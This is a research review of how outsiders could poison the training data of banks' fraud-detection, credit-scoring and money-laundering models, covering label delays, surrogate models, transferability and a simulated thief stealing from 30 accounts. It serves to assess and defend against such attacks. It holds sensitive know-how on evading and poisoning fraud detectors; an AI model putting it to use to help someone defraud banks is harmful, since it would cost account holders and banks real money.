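# Black-box data poisoning of machine learning models in banks: feasibility and likely impact

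## Bank models and what an outside attacker can reach

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine learning model's training records to change its later decisions. Banks use such models to catch fraudulent payments, decide who gets a loan and flag possible money laundering. They retrain them on records of customers' payments, loans and complaints, and some of those customers are criminals. Even if poisoning works in general, a criminal with no inside knowledge, who sees only that a payment went through or that an application failed, may not be able to do it to a bank's model. That depends largely on what the criminal can observe and which of their actions end up as training data.

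### From payment to training record

Payment fraud detection, credit scoring and money-laundering monitoring follow roughly the same loop. The bank gathers inputs about a case, the model turns them into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision or an alert. Later the bank learns the outcome, such as a cardholder disputing the payment or a borrower repaying, and attaches it to the record as a label. After an interval called the retraining cycle, the bank refits the model on newer labelled records.

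Card payments have the best public description. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a five-layer system modelled on that of an industrial partner. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance and the card's status. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, then refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. The bank authorises everything that passes. The system then compares each authorised payment with the cardholder's history (average spending, purchases per day, place of the last purchase) and scores it using more handwritten rules and a trained classifier. Investigators take the riskiest cases, phone the cardholder and record "genuine" or "fraudulent".

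Only the classifier learns from data, so poisoned data cannot directly change the handwritten rules around it. It could affect them indirectly, because fraud investigations usually lead to new rules or retraining data, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal for using language models to investigate fraud alerts. A bigger obstacle for an attacker is that the classifier's output is hard to observe. In this design, the approval a customer sees comes from the terminal and the blocking rules, before the classifier runs. The customer learns of the classifier's result later, if at all, through a phone call or a blocked card.

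Other systems do put a model in the real-time stage. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) describe one in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*. Its real-time stage has about a hundred milliseconds to decide and uses both simple rules and machine learning. But the bank tunes this stage to avoid refusing honest customers, which lets many frauds through, so an approval is weak evidence about how suspicious the payment looked. A fuller assessment takes longer. In the live system they measured, only 1% of fraudulent cards were out of action within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. It took a week to ten days to reach a large majority.

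Investigators also check very few cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) gives a figure of 100 alerts a day for its industrial case. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked with more than 75 million online card payments from three years, or about 68,000 a day. At that volume, 100 alerts would cover about one payment in 700. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different datasets. A single check also often yields several labels, because investigators review the card's other recent payments too. Still, nearly all labels have to come from elsewhere. A few come from cardholders who dispute a payment. Otherwise, if a certain number of days pass without a dispute, the bank counts the payment as genuine and adds it to the training set.

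That default probably matters more for poisoning than anything else in the design. A payment that nobody flags or disputes becomes a training example of honest behaviour, whoever made it. The wait before this happens varies: Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a month as an example, while the *Baseline fraud detection system* chapter of the Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook, assumes one week. The model is usually refitted once a day.

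Banks need not treat all labels alike, either. Carcillo and colleagues, in their experiments on detecting fraudulent cards, average two classifiers:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x) = w\,P_D(\text{fraud} \mid x) + (1-w)\,P_F(\text{fraud} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the payment, $P_D$ comes from a classifier trained on older payments whose labels have settled, $P_F$ comes from one trained on investigators' recent answers, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. An outsider could get a record into either training set. To enter the first, a record only has to go unnoticed, but it is one among tens of thousands a day. The second set is far smaller, so each record should have more influence. However, a payment usually has to look suspicious enough to raise an alert before it can enter the second set, and it gets a false "genuine" label only if it is still judged genuine after a call to the cardholder.

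Credit scoring follows the same loop, but much more slowly. The inputs come from the application form and credit reference agencies, the score estimates the risk of default, and the bank grants or refuses the loan by comparing the score with a cut-off. The label is whether the borrower repaid, which the bank learns only after months or years and only for loans it granted (the problem of selective labels). An attacker who wants to plant a misleading "repaid" record therefore has to obtain a real loan and repay it, which costs money.

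A high score in money-laundering monitoring usually triggers an alert rather than an immediate decision. An analyst then either closes the alert or reports the customer to the authorities. The bank does not tell the customer, and in many countries the law forbids it from doing so. Few of these cases end in a court ruling that the bank hears about, so in practice the label is the analyst's judgement.

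### Poisoning, evasion and extraction

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by when they happen. Poisoning happens while the model is being trained, and evasion happens afterwards. In evasion, the attacker shapes a single input so that the trained model misjudges it, without changing the model. A fraudster who picks an unremarkable amount for one stolen-card purchase is attempting evasion. If the purchase succeeds and the bank later trains on it as a genuine payment, it also poisons the training data, even if the fraudster didn't intend that.

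Some evasion attacks resemble poisoning. A customer who spends months building up an innocent-looking account history changes the record against which the bank compares the next payment, and that may well help a later fraud go undetected. But this is evasion rather than poisoning if the model would still treat everybody else exactly as before.

Model extraction means learning about a model, or copying it, by sending it inputs and collecting the answers. It does not change the bank's model or data. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an exact copy is impossible to obtain this way, and that even a functionally equivalent one generally takes too much computation to be practical. An attacker may need only a surrogate model, which is an imitation close enough to the bank's model for planning an attack. The plan then relies on transferability, the tendency of data crafted against one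 model to work against another.

Some poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse across the board, which in a bank could mean many false alarms. These would do harm even if the model missed no fraud, since Dal Pozzolo and colleagues observe that investigators might ignore alerts when too many prove false. Targeted poisoning changes decisions for a few chosen cases or one kind of customer, which is closer to what a thief wants. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model err only when a chosen pattern is present, so the attacker has to place the pattern in both the training data and the later input.

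Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system and can at most see its outputs. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge. For instance, they may know which features the bank computes but not the model's parameters.

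Research on banks does not always use "black-box" this strictly, so a list of what an experiment's attacker had is more informative than the label. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), a review with a co-author at the payments company Worldline, describes an earlier evasion study whose "black-box" attacker knew the past transactions on each card and held a dataset similar to the bank's. In the NIST taxonomy, access to data distributed like the training data is a common grey-box assumption. A thief who has watched a victim's account for months might know that much and hold such data, but a stranger with a freshly stolen card number would not.

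### Seeing decisions and writing records

The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe what an attacker knows, not what the attacker can do, and the phrase "black-box poisoning" obscures this difference. Vassilev and colleagues list query access (submitting inputs and receiving predictions) and training data control (inserting or modifying training records) as separate capabilities. Query access gives an attacker information, but poisoning also needs a write path, some route by which an outsider's actions become records in the training data.

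An outsider may be able to observe a model's outputs without influencing its training data, or the reverse. Someone who tries a hundred invented incomes in a lender's online eligibility checker may learn a good deal about the scoring model, but none of those attempts enters the training set if the lender trains only on loans it has granted. An honest shopkeeper's sales enter card-fraud training data every day, but the shopkeeper never sees a score. The distinction is less clear in banking because a single payment produces both a decision that the payer can observe and, if nobody disputes the payment, a training record.

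Even then the payer controls only part of the record. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated poisoning on data from real banks. They point out that an attacker submits a few raw fields, such as the amount, the recipient's account number and the time, but the model sees aggregates that the bank computes from account history. Lunghi and colleagues add that customers and fraudsters generally don't know some features, such as the recent number of frauds at a terminal.

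An attacker has even less control over the label, which, as Paladini and colleagues stress, the financial institution assigns. But in the card system above, the institution assigns most labels by waiting for a complaint, so a person who pays from their own account and doesn't complain has a fair chance of getting "genuine". A thief using someone else's card depends on the victim not noticing. Some recent systems, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, skip the investigator for very high-risk payments and ask the cardholder directly, for example by text message. If the bank trains on those replies, the customer effectively chooses the label.

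Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning "difficult to mount in the real world" because it requires control over the training process. The exceptions they list (a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service) all updated continuously on whatever outsiders submitted. A card-fraud model that a bank refits daily is closer to these systems than to a model it trains once. But every submission to the fraud model requires an account or a card and moves real money.

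The other obstacle is transaction volume. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that even many fraudsters working in parallel could inject enough transactions to matter, given how many a production system handles each day. But they also note that a classifier that a bank keeps retraining may rely disproportionately on recent data, which would give newly injected transactions more influence. Suppose 1,000 poisoned payments enter a stream of 68,000 a day. If the bank trains on three years of payments, the poison share (poisoned records as a fraction of all training records) is about 0.001%. If it trains on the last week only, the share is about 0.2%, more than 150 times as high. Whether an attack would work also depends on the model and on which records the attacker managed to plant.

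### The routes open to an outsider

Without breaking into anything, an outsider has these write paths:

- Their own payments and transfers, or those they make with stolen cards and hijacked accounts. Paladini and colleagues build their attack on this route: a transfer that the bank accepts as legitimate joins the training set.
- Applications for credit, provided the bank grants the loan and waits for the outcome.
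- Disputes, and replies to a bank's question about a payment. These are the only routes on which a customer supplies something close to the label itself. A false dispute would mark a genuine payment as fraud, but disputes go through an administrative procedure and leave a name attached.
- Data that the bank buys. FINOS, an industry foundation for open-source software in finance, names market data, credit references and the watchlists that banks use for identity and money-laundering checks. It offers no incident or measurement in support, so this is a list of places to look.
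- Public text, for banks whose models learn from it. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training. A fraud classifier that learns only from the bank's own payment table has no such opening.

A few newer models take labelled examples, called context rows, at the moment of prediction and need no refit. An attacker could poison these models by getting data into the store that holds the examples.

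Insider access and network intrusion fall outside the black-box case. An employee or intruder who can edit the fraud table can relabel records directly, without inferring anything from decisions. Data the bank buys can be altered by an outsider, such as a borrower whose ordinary conduct shapes their own credit file, or by an intruder who hacks the credit agency. FINOS's entry covers both kinds of attacker, since it also includes an adversary who changes labels from fraudulent to legitimate, which customers cannot ordinarily do to records the bank already holds.

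The table compares the main systems. "Varies" means that banks differ. Entries without a named source describe ordinary banking practice and are not based on measurements.

| System | What an outsider sees | How their data gets in | Who sets the label | How long the label takes | How often the bank refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Approval or refusal at once; per Lunghi and colleagues, an approved payment can still lead to a blocked card later | Per Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, authorised payments join the training set once their labels settle | Per Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators for a few, disputing cardholders for some, "genuine" by default for the rest; per Fraud Detection Handbook, sometimes the cardholder by text message (varies) | Per Nguyen and colleagues, within a day for 30% of fraudulent cards and within a week to ten days for a large majority; per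 Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a month, for example, for undisputed payments (varies) | Per Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, usually once a day (varies) |
| Online bank transfers | Whether the transfer goes through | Per Paladini and colleagues, transfers that the bank accepts as legitimate | Per Paladini and colleagues, the bank | Varies; a fraud may wait until the account holder notices | Varies; Paladini and colleagues test several schedules |
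| Credit scoring | Approval or refusal, sometimes a price or a limit (varies) | Loans that the bank grants; per FINOS, also bought credit references | The borrower's repayment record; nobody for refused applicants | Months to years (varies) | Varies; a new loan is of little use until its outcome is known |
| Money-laundering alerts | Little or nothing; at most questions or a closed account | The customer's own payments; per FINOS, also bought watchlists | The bank's analysts | Varies | Varies |

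Card payments and transfers give an outsider the quickest feedback and the most frequent chances to add training data, which is presumably why Paladini and colleagues could build a working simulation around transfers. A credit applicant gets a clear answer, but it may take years before their record is used for training, and the bank may have replaced the model by then. An outsider can add data to money-laundering monitoring as easily as to payment models, since every transfer passes through it, but the customer gets almost no sign of whether the model has changed.

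## What theory says about poisoning without inside knowledge

An attacker has to choose the records to plant before the bank trains on them, so a good choice depends on predicting how the bank's model will respond. Researchers write this as a two-level optimisation problem, with the bank's training nested inside the attacker's planning. Cinà (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on poisoning, gives a general form, slightly simplified here:

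$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(V, \theta^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta)$$

The part after "subject to" is the bank's ordinary training. $D$ is the set of clean records and $D_p^{\delta}$ is the set of records the attacker plants. The bank looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise its training objective $\mathcal{L}$ on both sets together, and $\theta^\star$ is the result. The attacker controls only $\delta$, the details of the planted records, and must choose it from the feasible set $\Delta$ (a payment can't exceed the account's balance, for instance). The attacker measures the damage as the model's error $L$ on $V$, a set of clean records, and picks $\delta$ so that the trained model performs badly on them.

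That version suits a saboteur, but a thief would rather leave most decisions unchanged. Cinà gives a targeted version, in which the attacker minimises $L(V, \theta^\star) + L(V_t, \theta^\star)$. In a bank, $V_t$ would hold frauds like those the thief is planning, labelled "genuine". The first term keeps the model accurate for everybody else, which makes the attack harder to notice.

An attacker who knows everything can work towards a solution in small steps, changing a planted record slightly and calculating how the bank's fit would respond. For models with smooth training objectives, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive the slope to follow. When the planted record $x$ affects the error only through training, it is

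$$\nabla_x L = -\,(\nabla_x \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_\theta^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L$$

The factors, from right to left, are how the error on $V$ depends on the parameters, how strongly the training data constrain the parameters, and how a change to the record alters its pull on them. Calculating these requires the bank's features, model type and training data, none of which an outsider has. An outsider can instead build a surrogate of the bank's model or estimate the slope from the bank's answers.

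### Planning the attack on an imitation

The attacker gathers data that resemble the bank's, trains a model on them, solves the two-level problem for that model and plants the resulting records in the real system. Paladini and colleagues give the attacker a surrogate in their simulation of bank fraud. Whether the records work on the real model is a matter of transferability, for which Demontis and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

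$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla L \rVert \cos\varphi$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the extra error that the attack causes in the real model, $\varepsilon$ is how far the attacker changes a record from its starting point, and $\lVert \nabla L \rVert$ is how sensitive the real model is to such changes. $\varphi$ is the angle between the direction that looks most damaging on the surrogate and the direction that is most damaging to the real model. A perfect surrogate has $\cos\varphi = 1$, while at a right angle $\cos\varphi = 0$ and the attack has no effect. The rule assumes that the error grows in proportion to the change, so it is reliable only for small changes or fairly smooth models.

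Demontis and colleagues used handwritten digits and photographs of faces to test whether poison designed on a surrogate model also harms a target model that the attacker cannot query. The poison transferred between several kinds of model, usually best when the surrogate was about as complex as the target. Occasionally it did more damage than poison designed on the target itself, because a smoother surrogate can be easier to optimise against. But the digit models learned from only 500 clean images, and the attacker could add up to 125 poisoned ones, or 20% of the resulting training set.

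The bigger problem with applying this result to banking is that the attacker, although called "black-box", knew which features the model used. That assumption is reasonable for images, where the features are the pixels, but an outsider can only guess which aggregates of account history a bank's model uses.

### Which missing knowledge hurts most

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measured what such gaps cost. Their FAIL framework describes an attacker along four dimensions:

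- **Features:** which of the model's inputs the attacker knows about.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
- **Instances:** which training records the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Suciu and colleagues applied the framework to a detector of malicious Android apps, a linear model with 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker wanted one malicious app to pass as harmless, so they planted harmless apps that shared some of its features in the training data. The planted apps made up at most 0.5% of the training set, and the attacker had no control over their labels. Across 1,717 attempted attacks per setting, Suciu and colleagues compared how often the attack seemed to succeed on the attacker's surrogate model with how often it succeeded on the real detector.

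| What the attacker lacked | Seemed to succeed | Did succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Knowledge of about 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knowledge of about 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 38–42% | 33–35% |
| 90% of the training records | 69% | 27% |
| All the training records, with similar ones as a substitute | 36–53% | 21–29% |
| The ability to change about 60% of the features | 32% | 32% |

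Not knowing all the features lowered the attack's success rate the most, and it also made the attacker overestimate that rate. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features would have expected nearly four in five attacks to work, but only about one in thirty did. This mistake would be expensive for a fraudster who has to make a real transaction to plant each record. Not knowing the algorithm mattered much less, so a bank gains little by hiding which one it uses.

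The ranking doesn't hold for every model. When Suciu and colleagues attacked an image classifier, between 62% and 78% of attacks succeeded whichever kind of knowledge the attacker lacked, compared with 70% with full knowledge. Bank models seem closer to the malware detector, since both use some inputs that an outsider could guess and others that an outsider wouldn't know exist. The comparison is loose, though, because a fraud model has far fewer features than the detector and many of them overlap (spending over a day and over a week, for instance), so missing some of them might weaken a surrogate less.

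Even an attacker who knows everything about a system can fail if they can influence too few of its features. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker could post tweets but not edit the databases, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. Against a system that predicts data breaches, 63% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could influence more features, and 5% when they could influence fewer. A credit applicant has little influence over most of the data a credit agency holds, so their success rate would probably be closer to the low figures.

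### Learning from the bank's answers

An attacker without a good surrogate might try to measure the slope directly. This is a standard approach in evasion, where the attacker submits an input, changes one field slightly, resubmits it and sees how the score moves. Each score comes back immediately, and it comes from the model the attacker wants to fool.

A query shows how the bank's current model treats a payment, but a poisoning attacker needs to know how the model would change if the bank trained on that payment. The only direct way to find out is to plant the payment, wait for the bank to refit the model and query again. If the bank refits every two weeks, the attacker gets 26 trials a year. For an attack using ten payments with three adjustable fields each, testing every field in both directions would take 60 refits, or more than two years. That would give a single estimate of the slope,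 and an optimisation normally needs many. Some methods change every field at once in a random direction and need only two refits per estimate, but those estimates are much noisier.

The calculation assumes that the bank refits its model every fortnight. A bank that refits a card-fraud model every day produces 365 versions a year. But if an undisputed payment takes a month to enter the training set, an attacker who waits for the result of each trial before designing the next can complete only about 12 trials a year. The approach is close to hopeless against credit scoring, where labels take months or years to arrive.

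The results of these trials would also be hard to interpret. A bank usually reveals only a yes or a no, so the attacker can't see most small shifts in the score. Each refit also includes thousands of other customers' records, and the attacker has no copy of the model trained without the poison to compare against. Records from earlier trials stay in the training data and affect the results of later ones. An attacker with many accounts could run trials in parallel if the bank fits a separate model to each customer, but not if all customers share one model.

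Cinà's thesis includes a poisoning attack that relies only on queries. It targets a clustering algorithm, which sorts records into groups without labels. The attacker submits altered data, sees the new grouping and improves the alterations with a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and recombines the best attempts. This can work because clustering has no separate training stage, so the attacker sees the effect of the poison immediately after every query. An attacker wouldn't get this immediate feedback from a bank that refits its model on a schedule.

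Queries can still help indirectly by making a surrogate model more accurate. The attack then depends on transferability again, and on how well the attacker guesses the bank's features and training data.

### How far a few records can move a model

Even well-chosen poison has to compete with the honest records. The simplest case is an average, which is itself a small fitted model: it is the value that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data. If $n$ records have an average of $\mu$ and an attacker adds $m$ records with the value $x$, the average moves by

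$$\frac{m\,(x-\mu)}{n+m}$$

This equals the poison share, $m/(n+m)$, multiplied by the distance between the planted value and the old average.

If a customer has 40 past payments that average €200, four payments of €350 raise the average by $4 \times 150 / 44$, to about €213.60. Adding the same four payments to a bank-wide set of 470,000 payments, also with an average of €200, raises the average by about a tenth of a cent. An attacker would need 47,000 payments of €350, worth more than €16 million in total, to raise the bank-wide average by about €13.60 as well.

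The first case is poisoning only if the bank fits a separate model, or profile, to each customer. It is evasion if the average is just one input to a shared model.

In many real models, the weight of one record shrinks as the training set grows, much as it does in an average. The middle factor in the slope formula above captures this effect, because each additional honest record makes the parameters harder to move. A small number of planted records can therefore noticeably shift customer-level profiles, models for new products with little history, models that a bank trains on a short recent window, and the classifier that Carcillo and colleagues train on investigators' recent answers. Someone with a handful of accounts cannot noticeably shift a stable model with a few dozen features and years of data, unless the planted values are extreme.

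Because fraud is rare, the share of poisoned records can make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a model is trained on 470,000 payments, of which 940 are frauds, and the victims of 47 of those frauds never notice. Those 47 payments are wrongly labelled genuine. They make up only 0.01% of all records, but mislabelling them removes 5% of the fraud examples the model learns from.

An attacker also may not need to change the whole model. A flexible model, such as a deep decision tree or a neural network, can change its answer in one small region and leave the rest as it was. The difficulty of the attack then depends roughly on how many honest records lie near the planted ones, and there may be very few for an unusual kind of payment. Suciu and colleagues' fully informed attacker needed 77 planted apps on average in successful attacks on the malware detector, or about 0.09% of the training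 set, and the detector's overall performance barely changed. That detector was linear, but it had half a million features, most of them absent from any given app, so many of its weights presumably depended on few honest records. A logistic regression with 30 well-populated features gives an attacker much less room to change one region without affecting the rest.

The attack on the image classifier succeeded in 70% of cases, with an average of 16 planted images per success. The images' share of the full dataset is a poor measure of their influence, because the researchers fed them to an already trained network in small batches in which at least one image in eight was poisoned. Planted records would have a similar advantage at a bank that updates its model on small batches of new data.

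### Wrong labels in linear models and tree ensembles

An outsider could most plausibly poison a bank's training data by adding a record with the wrong label, such as a fraud that nobody reports. Wrong labels affect some models more than others. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared two linear models with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They mislabelled a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and measured how far accuracy fell on clean test images.

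| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | Fall at 5% | Fall at 10% | Fall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 points | 4.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Digits | Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 points | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
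| Clothing | Linear support vector machine | 76.7% | 5.2 points | 6.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The forest's accuracy hardly changed. Its smallest fall, 0.2 points, amounts to four test images. The study used a single random seed, so differences of that size may well be due to chance.

The likely reason is how the models store what they learn. A linear model has one weight per feature (per class, where there are several classes), and every record affects the same weights, so a mislabelled record affects decisions everywhere. A tree divides the records into small groups, and a wrong label mostly affects its own group. Random errors push decisions in different directions, so in a random forest the other trees tend to outvote a tree that is wrong. Demontis and colleagues also found random forests "quite robust" to poison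 designed using other models. They suggest that a model with this much capacity can fit the poisoned records without changing how it treats the rest.

This protection depends on the errors being random, or at least on the poison having been designed for another kind of model. In a second experiment, Khan and Abusaqer planted a backdoor by stamping a small white square on some training images and giving them all the same false label. Even at a poison share of 5%, the forest put 99% to 100% of stamped test images into the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on clean images changed by less than a percentage point. The trees could learn to split on the square. Demontis and colleagues did not design their poison for forests, because their method needs gradients and trees have none. Suciu and colleagues attacked a random forest that predicted data breaches, and their targeted poison succeeded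 in 34% of attempts. A bank with a tree ensemble therefore has some protection against random wrong labels, but much less against consistent ones.

Khan and Abusaqer's percentages shouldn't be applied to a bank. Even 5%, the lowest share they poisoned, would mean about 3,400 payments a day in a stream of 68,000. Their ten classes were balanced, but fraud is so rare that a model that misses every case can still be more than 99% accurate. They also changed labels directly, which a bank's customers can't do, and chose the errors at random. A fraudster's missed frauds would all be wrongly labelled as legitimate and would probably resemble one another. They didn't test gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones and so may fit wrong labels that a random forest would average away.

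### Strong poison is easier to spot

A planted record changes a model only if it differs from what the model would have predicted anyway. Cinà points out that this difference also makes detection possible, since effective poison tends to look like an outlier. The simplest example is an average. To move the bank-wide average payment by €13.60 with only four payments, an attacker would have to make each one about €1.6 million, which any bank would notice. With ordinary-looking payments of €350, the attacker would need 47,000.

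Suciu and colleagues describe the same trade-off for targeted attacks. The more closely a planted record resembles the case the attacker wants misjudged, the fewer records the attack needs, but the more likely it is that whoever labels the record will give it a label the attacker doesn't want. In a bank, a planted payment that looks too much like the planned fraud may trigger an alert. If an investigator then marks it "fraudulent", the bank gains a training example that makes the planned fraud easier to catch.

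An attacker must make a similar compromise over how many records to poison. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, note that mislabelling more records can do more damage, but a large fraction of wrong labels may arouse suspicion. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, call the two mistakes over-poisoning and under-poisoning. Over-poisoning produces an effect that survives attempts to repair the model, but makes the attack easier to detect. If the attacker under-poisons, the attack stays hidden, but the defender can remove its effect with little effort, even without knowing that it took place.

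Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired every backdoored image model they tried, using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data for one dataset and 2.5% for another. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. A bank has no exact equivalent, although refitting on newer, cleaner data as old records drop out of the training window should also gradually remove weak poison.

The trade-off limits attackers but doesn't rule them out. In Suciu and colleagues' four test systems, the poisoned models kept 97% to 100% of their original performance on average, so someone watching only overall accuracy would have noticed little. The planted records could also pass as normal. The researchers submitted more than 19,000 altered apps to VirusTotal, the virus-scanning service that supplied the detector's labels, and it labelled 89% of them harmless. But the researchers could check those labels and measure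 the damage to the real model. A black-box attacker has to guess how much poison to use, and may not learn that the guess was wrong until the planned fraud fails.

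## Simulated poisoning of bank fraud detection

An attacker targeting a real bank would simultaneously face hidden features, slow refits and a detector that can end the attack at any moment. Paladini and colleagues, at the Politecnico di Milano, simulated this by replaying real transfers from an Italian bank and having an imaginary thief steal from 30 customers for up to eight weeks. The black-box version of the thief took between €41,995 and €349,876. That result is hard to interpret, because the thief knew more than the term "black-box" implies and because the simulation doesn't separate poisoning from repeated evasion.

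### Real transfers, mostly artificial frauds

The bank's side of the simulation used 470,950 transfers by 58,504 customers. Experts had checked them by hand, and all were legitimate. Paladini and colleagues added a file of 627 transfers containing real frauds, plus about 4,200 artificial frauds they had created. These copied two common schemes, in which a criminal either steals a customer's login details or redirects a transfer the customer is making. The finished dataset held 475,767 transfers from October 2014 to February 2015. Just over 1% were frauds, and at least 85% of those were artificial.

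Paladini and colleagues built six detectors on these data:

- logistic regression
- a linear support vector machine
- a small neural network
- a random forest
- XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees
- an "active learning" detector, which pairs the random forest with an autoencoder (a neural network that flags records unlike those it has learned from)

Each detector was a single model for all customers, so an attacker had to shift the bank-wide model, not just one customer's profile. Each used 30 to 34 features, mostly totals, counts and averages of a customer's recent transfers.

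The detectors caught over 90% of ordinary frauds but also flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers. With about 170,000 transfers in the two test months, that is roughly 120 to 250 false alarms a day. A bank without the staff to check so many alerts would have to make its detector less sensitive, which would let more of the thief's transfers through. The simulated attacker may therefore have faced a stricter detector than a real bank would use.

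### How the simulated attack works

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) showed that a criminal can train a surrogate model and use it to prepare frauds that the bank's detector misses. Paladini and colleagues built their method on this attack, repeating it over several rounds while the bank kept retraining its detector.

The thief starts with access to the victims' accounts, for example through malware, and can read each victim's past transfers and send new ones. In each round, the thief drafts transfers that resemble the victim's habits and tests them on the surrogate model, which rejects about nine in ten. The thief then submits the rest to the bank.

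If the bank's detector flags a transfer, the bank puts the account on hold and the attack on that victim ends. Otherwise the money leaves, and the transfer enters the training data labelled as legitimate. The bank retrains its detector on the new data. The thief then tries larger and more frequent transfers, and the cycle repeats.

Paladini and colleagues tested three levels of aggressiveness and retraining cycles of one and two weeks. They found no substantial difference between the cycles and published full tables only for the two-week cycle. Each figure is an average over three simulations.

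Every record the thief plants is a theft that the detector missed. The thief doesn't solve the two-level optimisation problem from the theory of poisoning to find the records that would do most damage to the refitted model, so a better-planned attack might get more out of the same number of records. Paladini and colleagues leave that attack for future work.

### What the black-box attacker took

The table gives the range over the three levels of aggressiveness. A victim counts as "protected" if the detector flagged at least one fraudulent transfer from their account, even if the thief had already taken money by then.

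| Detector | Genuine transfers wrongly flagged before the attack | Total taken from 30 victims | Victims protected | Submitted frauds accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | €46,622–€62,549 | 83–88% | 53–64% |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €41,995–€65,107 | 87–91% | 49–62% |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €146,790–€264,530 | 71–72% | 69–70% |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €230,800–€299,681 | 58–70% | 73–79% |
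| Neural network | 4.6% | €217,882–€309,195 | 54–62% | 75–83% |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €187,034–€349,876 | 57–67% | 74–76% |

The average loss per victim was therefore between about €1,400 and €11,700. These sums are gross, before deducting what the thief would spend on malware and receiving accounts or any money the bank might recover.

Paladini and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the type of model, and observe that simpler ones such as logistic regression and the support vector machine lost the most. The false-alarm rates suggest another explanation, because the more false alarms a detector raised, the smaller its average loss. Active learning raised the most and lost about €53,000, while the support vector machine raised the fewest and lost about €291,000. The random forest may have done well largely because it was set to flag transactions more readily. Testing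 this would require adjusting all six detectors to the same false-alarm rate and repeating the attack.

The figures are also noisy, because the victims were chosen at random and some had much more money moving through their accounts than others. When Paladini and colleagues tested outlier filters that did not help, the average black-box losses still changed by between −19% and +46%, which they attributed to the choice of victims. So the fivefold gap between the random forest and the support vector machine is probably real, but smaller differences, such as many of those between levels of aggressiveness, may not be.

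### About a hundred poisoned records

The poison share ran from 0.011% to 0.024% across all the black-box tests, or about 55 to 113 transfers out of 475,767. With 30 victims, that is two to four successful thefts per victim, which is plausible. The published tables are easy to misread because they give the share as values such as "135.20%" next to a scale factor of 10⁻⁴, which makes the true figure 0.0135%.

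These shares are hundreds of times smaller than the 5% to 20% common in image experiments. If a hundred ordinary-looking transfers did change a bank-wide model, the volume of legitimate data would protect banks much less than you would expect from simple averages.

The planted transfers had more weight than their share of the data implies, for two reasons. The detectors counted recent transfers more heavily, although the dataset covers less than five months and the newest records counted only about twice as much as the oldest. Frauds are also rare, so the number of planted transfers equaled 1% to 2% of the number of frauds in the data.

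### More knowledge and bigger thefts

The grey-box attacker knew which features the detector used and when the bank retrained it, but this barely helped. It stole between €50,892 and €388,342, and did better than the black-box attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of detector and aggressiveness but worse in the other seven. The random forest was the only detector against which the extra knowledge helped at every level of aggressiveness.

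The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector and submitted only transfers that the copy had accepted, so the bank never flagged any of them. The largest theft, against the support vector machine, was €1,029,231. Against the random forest, the white-box attacker stole about five to six times as much as the black-box attacker. Paladini and colleagues consider such complete knowledge hardly achievable in practice and present these figures as a worst case.

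Missing features hurt the attacker most in Suciu and colleagues' malware experiments, so the feature list might have been expected to help the thief more than it did. The most likely reason it didn't is that the black-box thief already had most of the list.

### How little the attacker really knew

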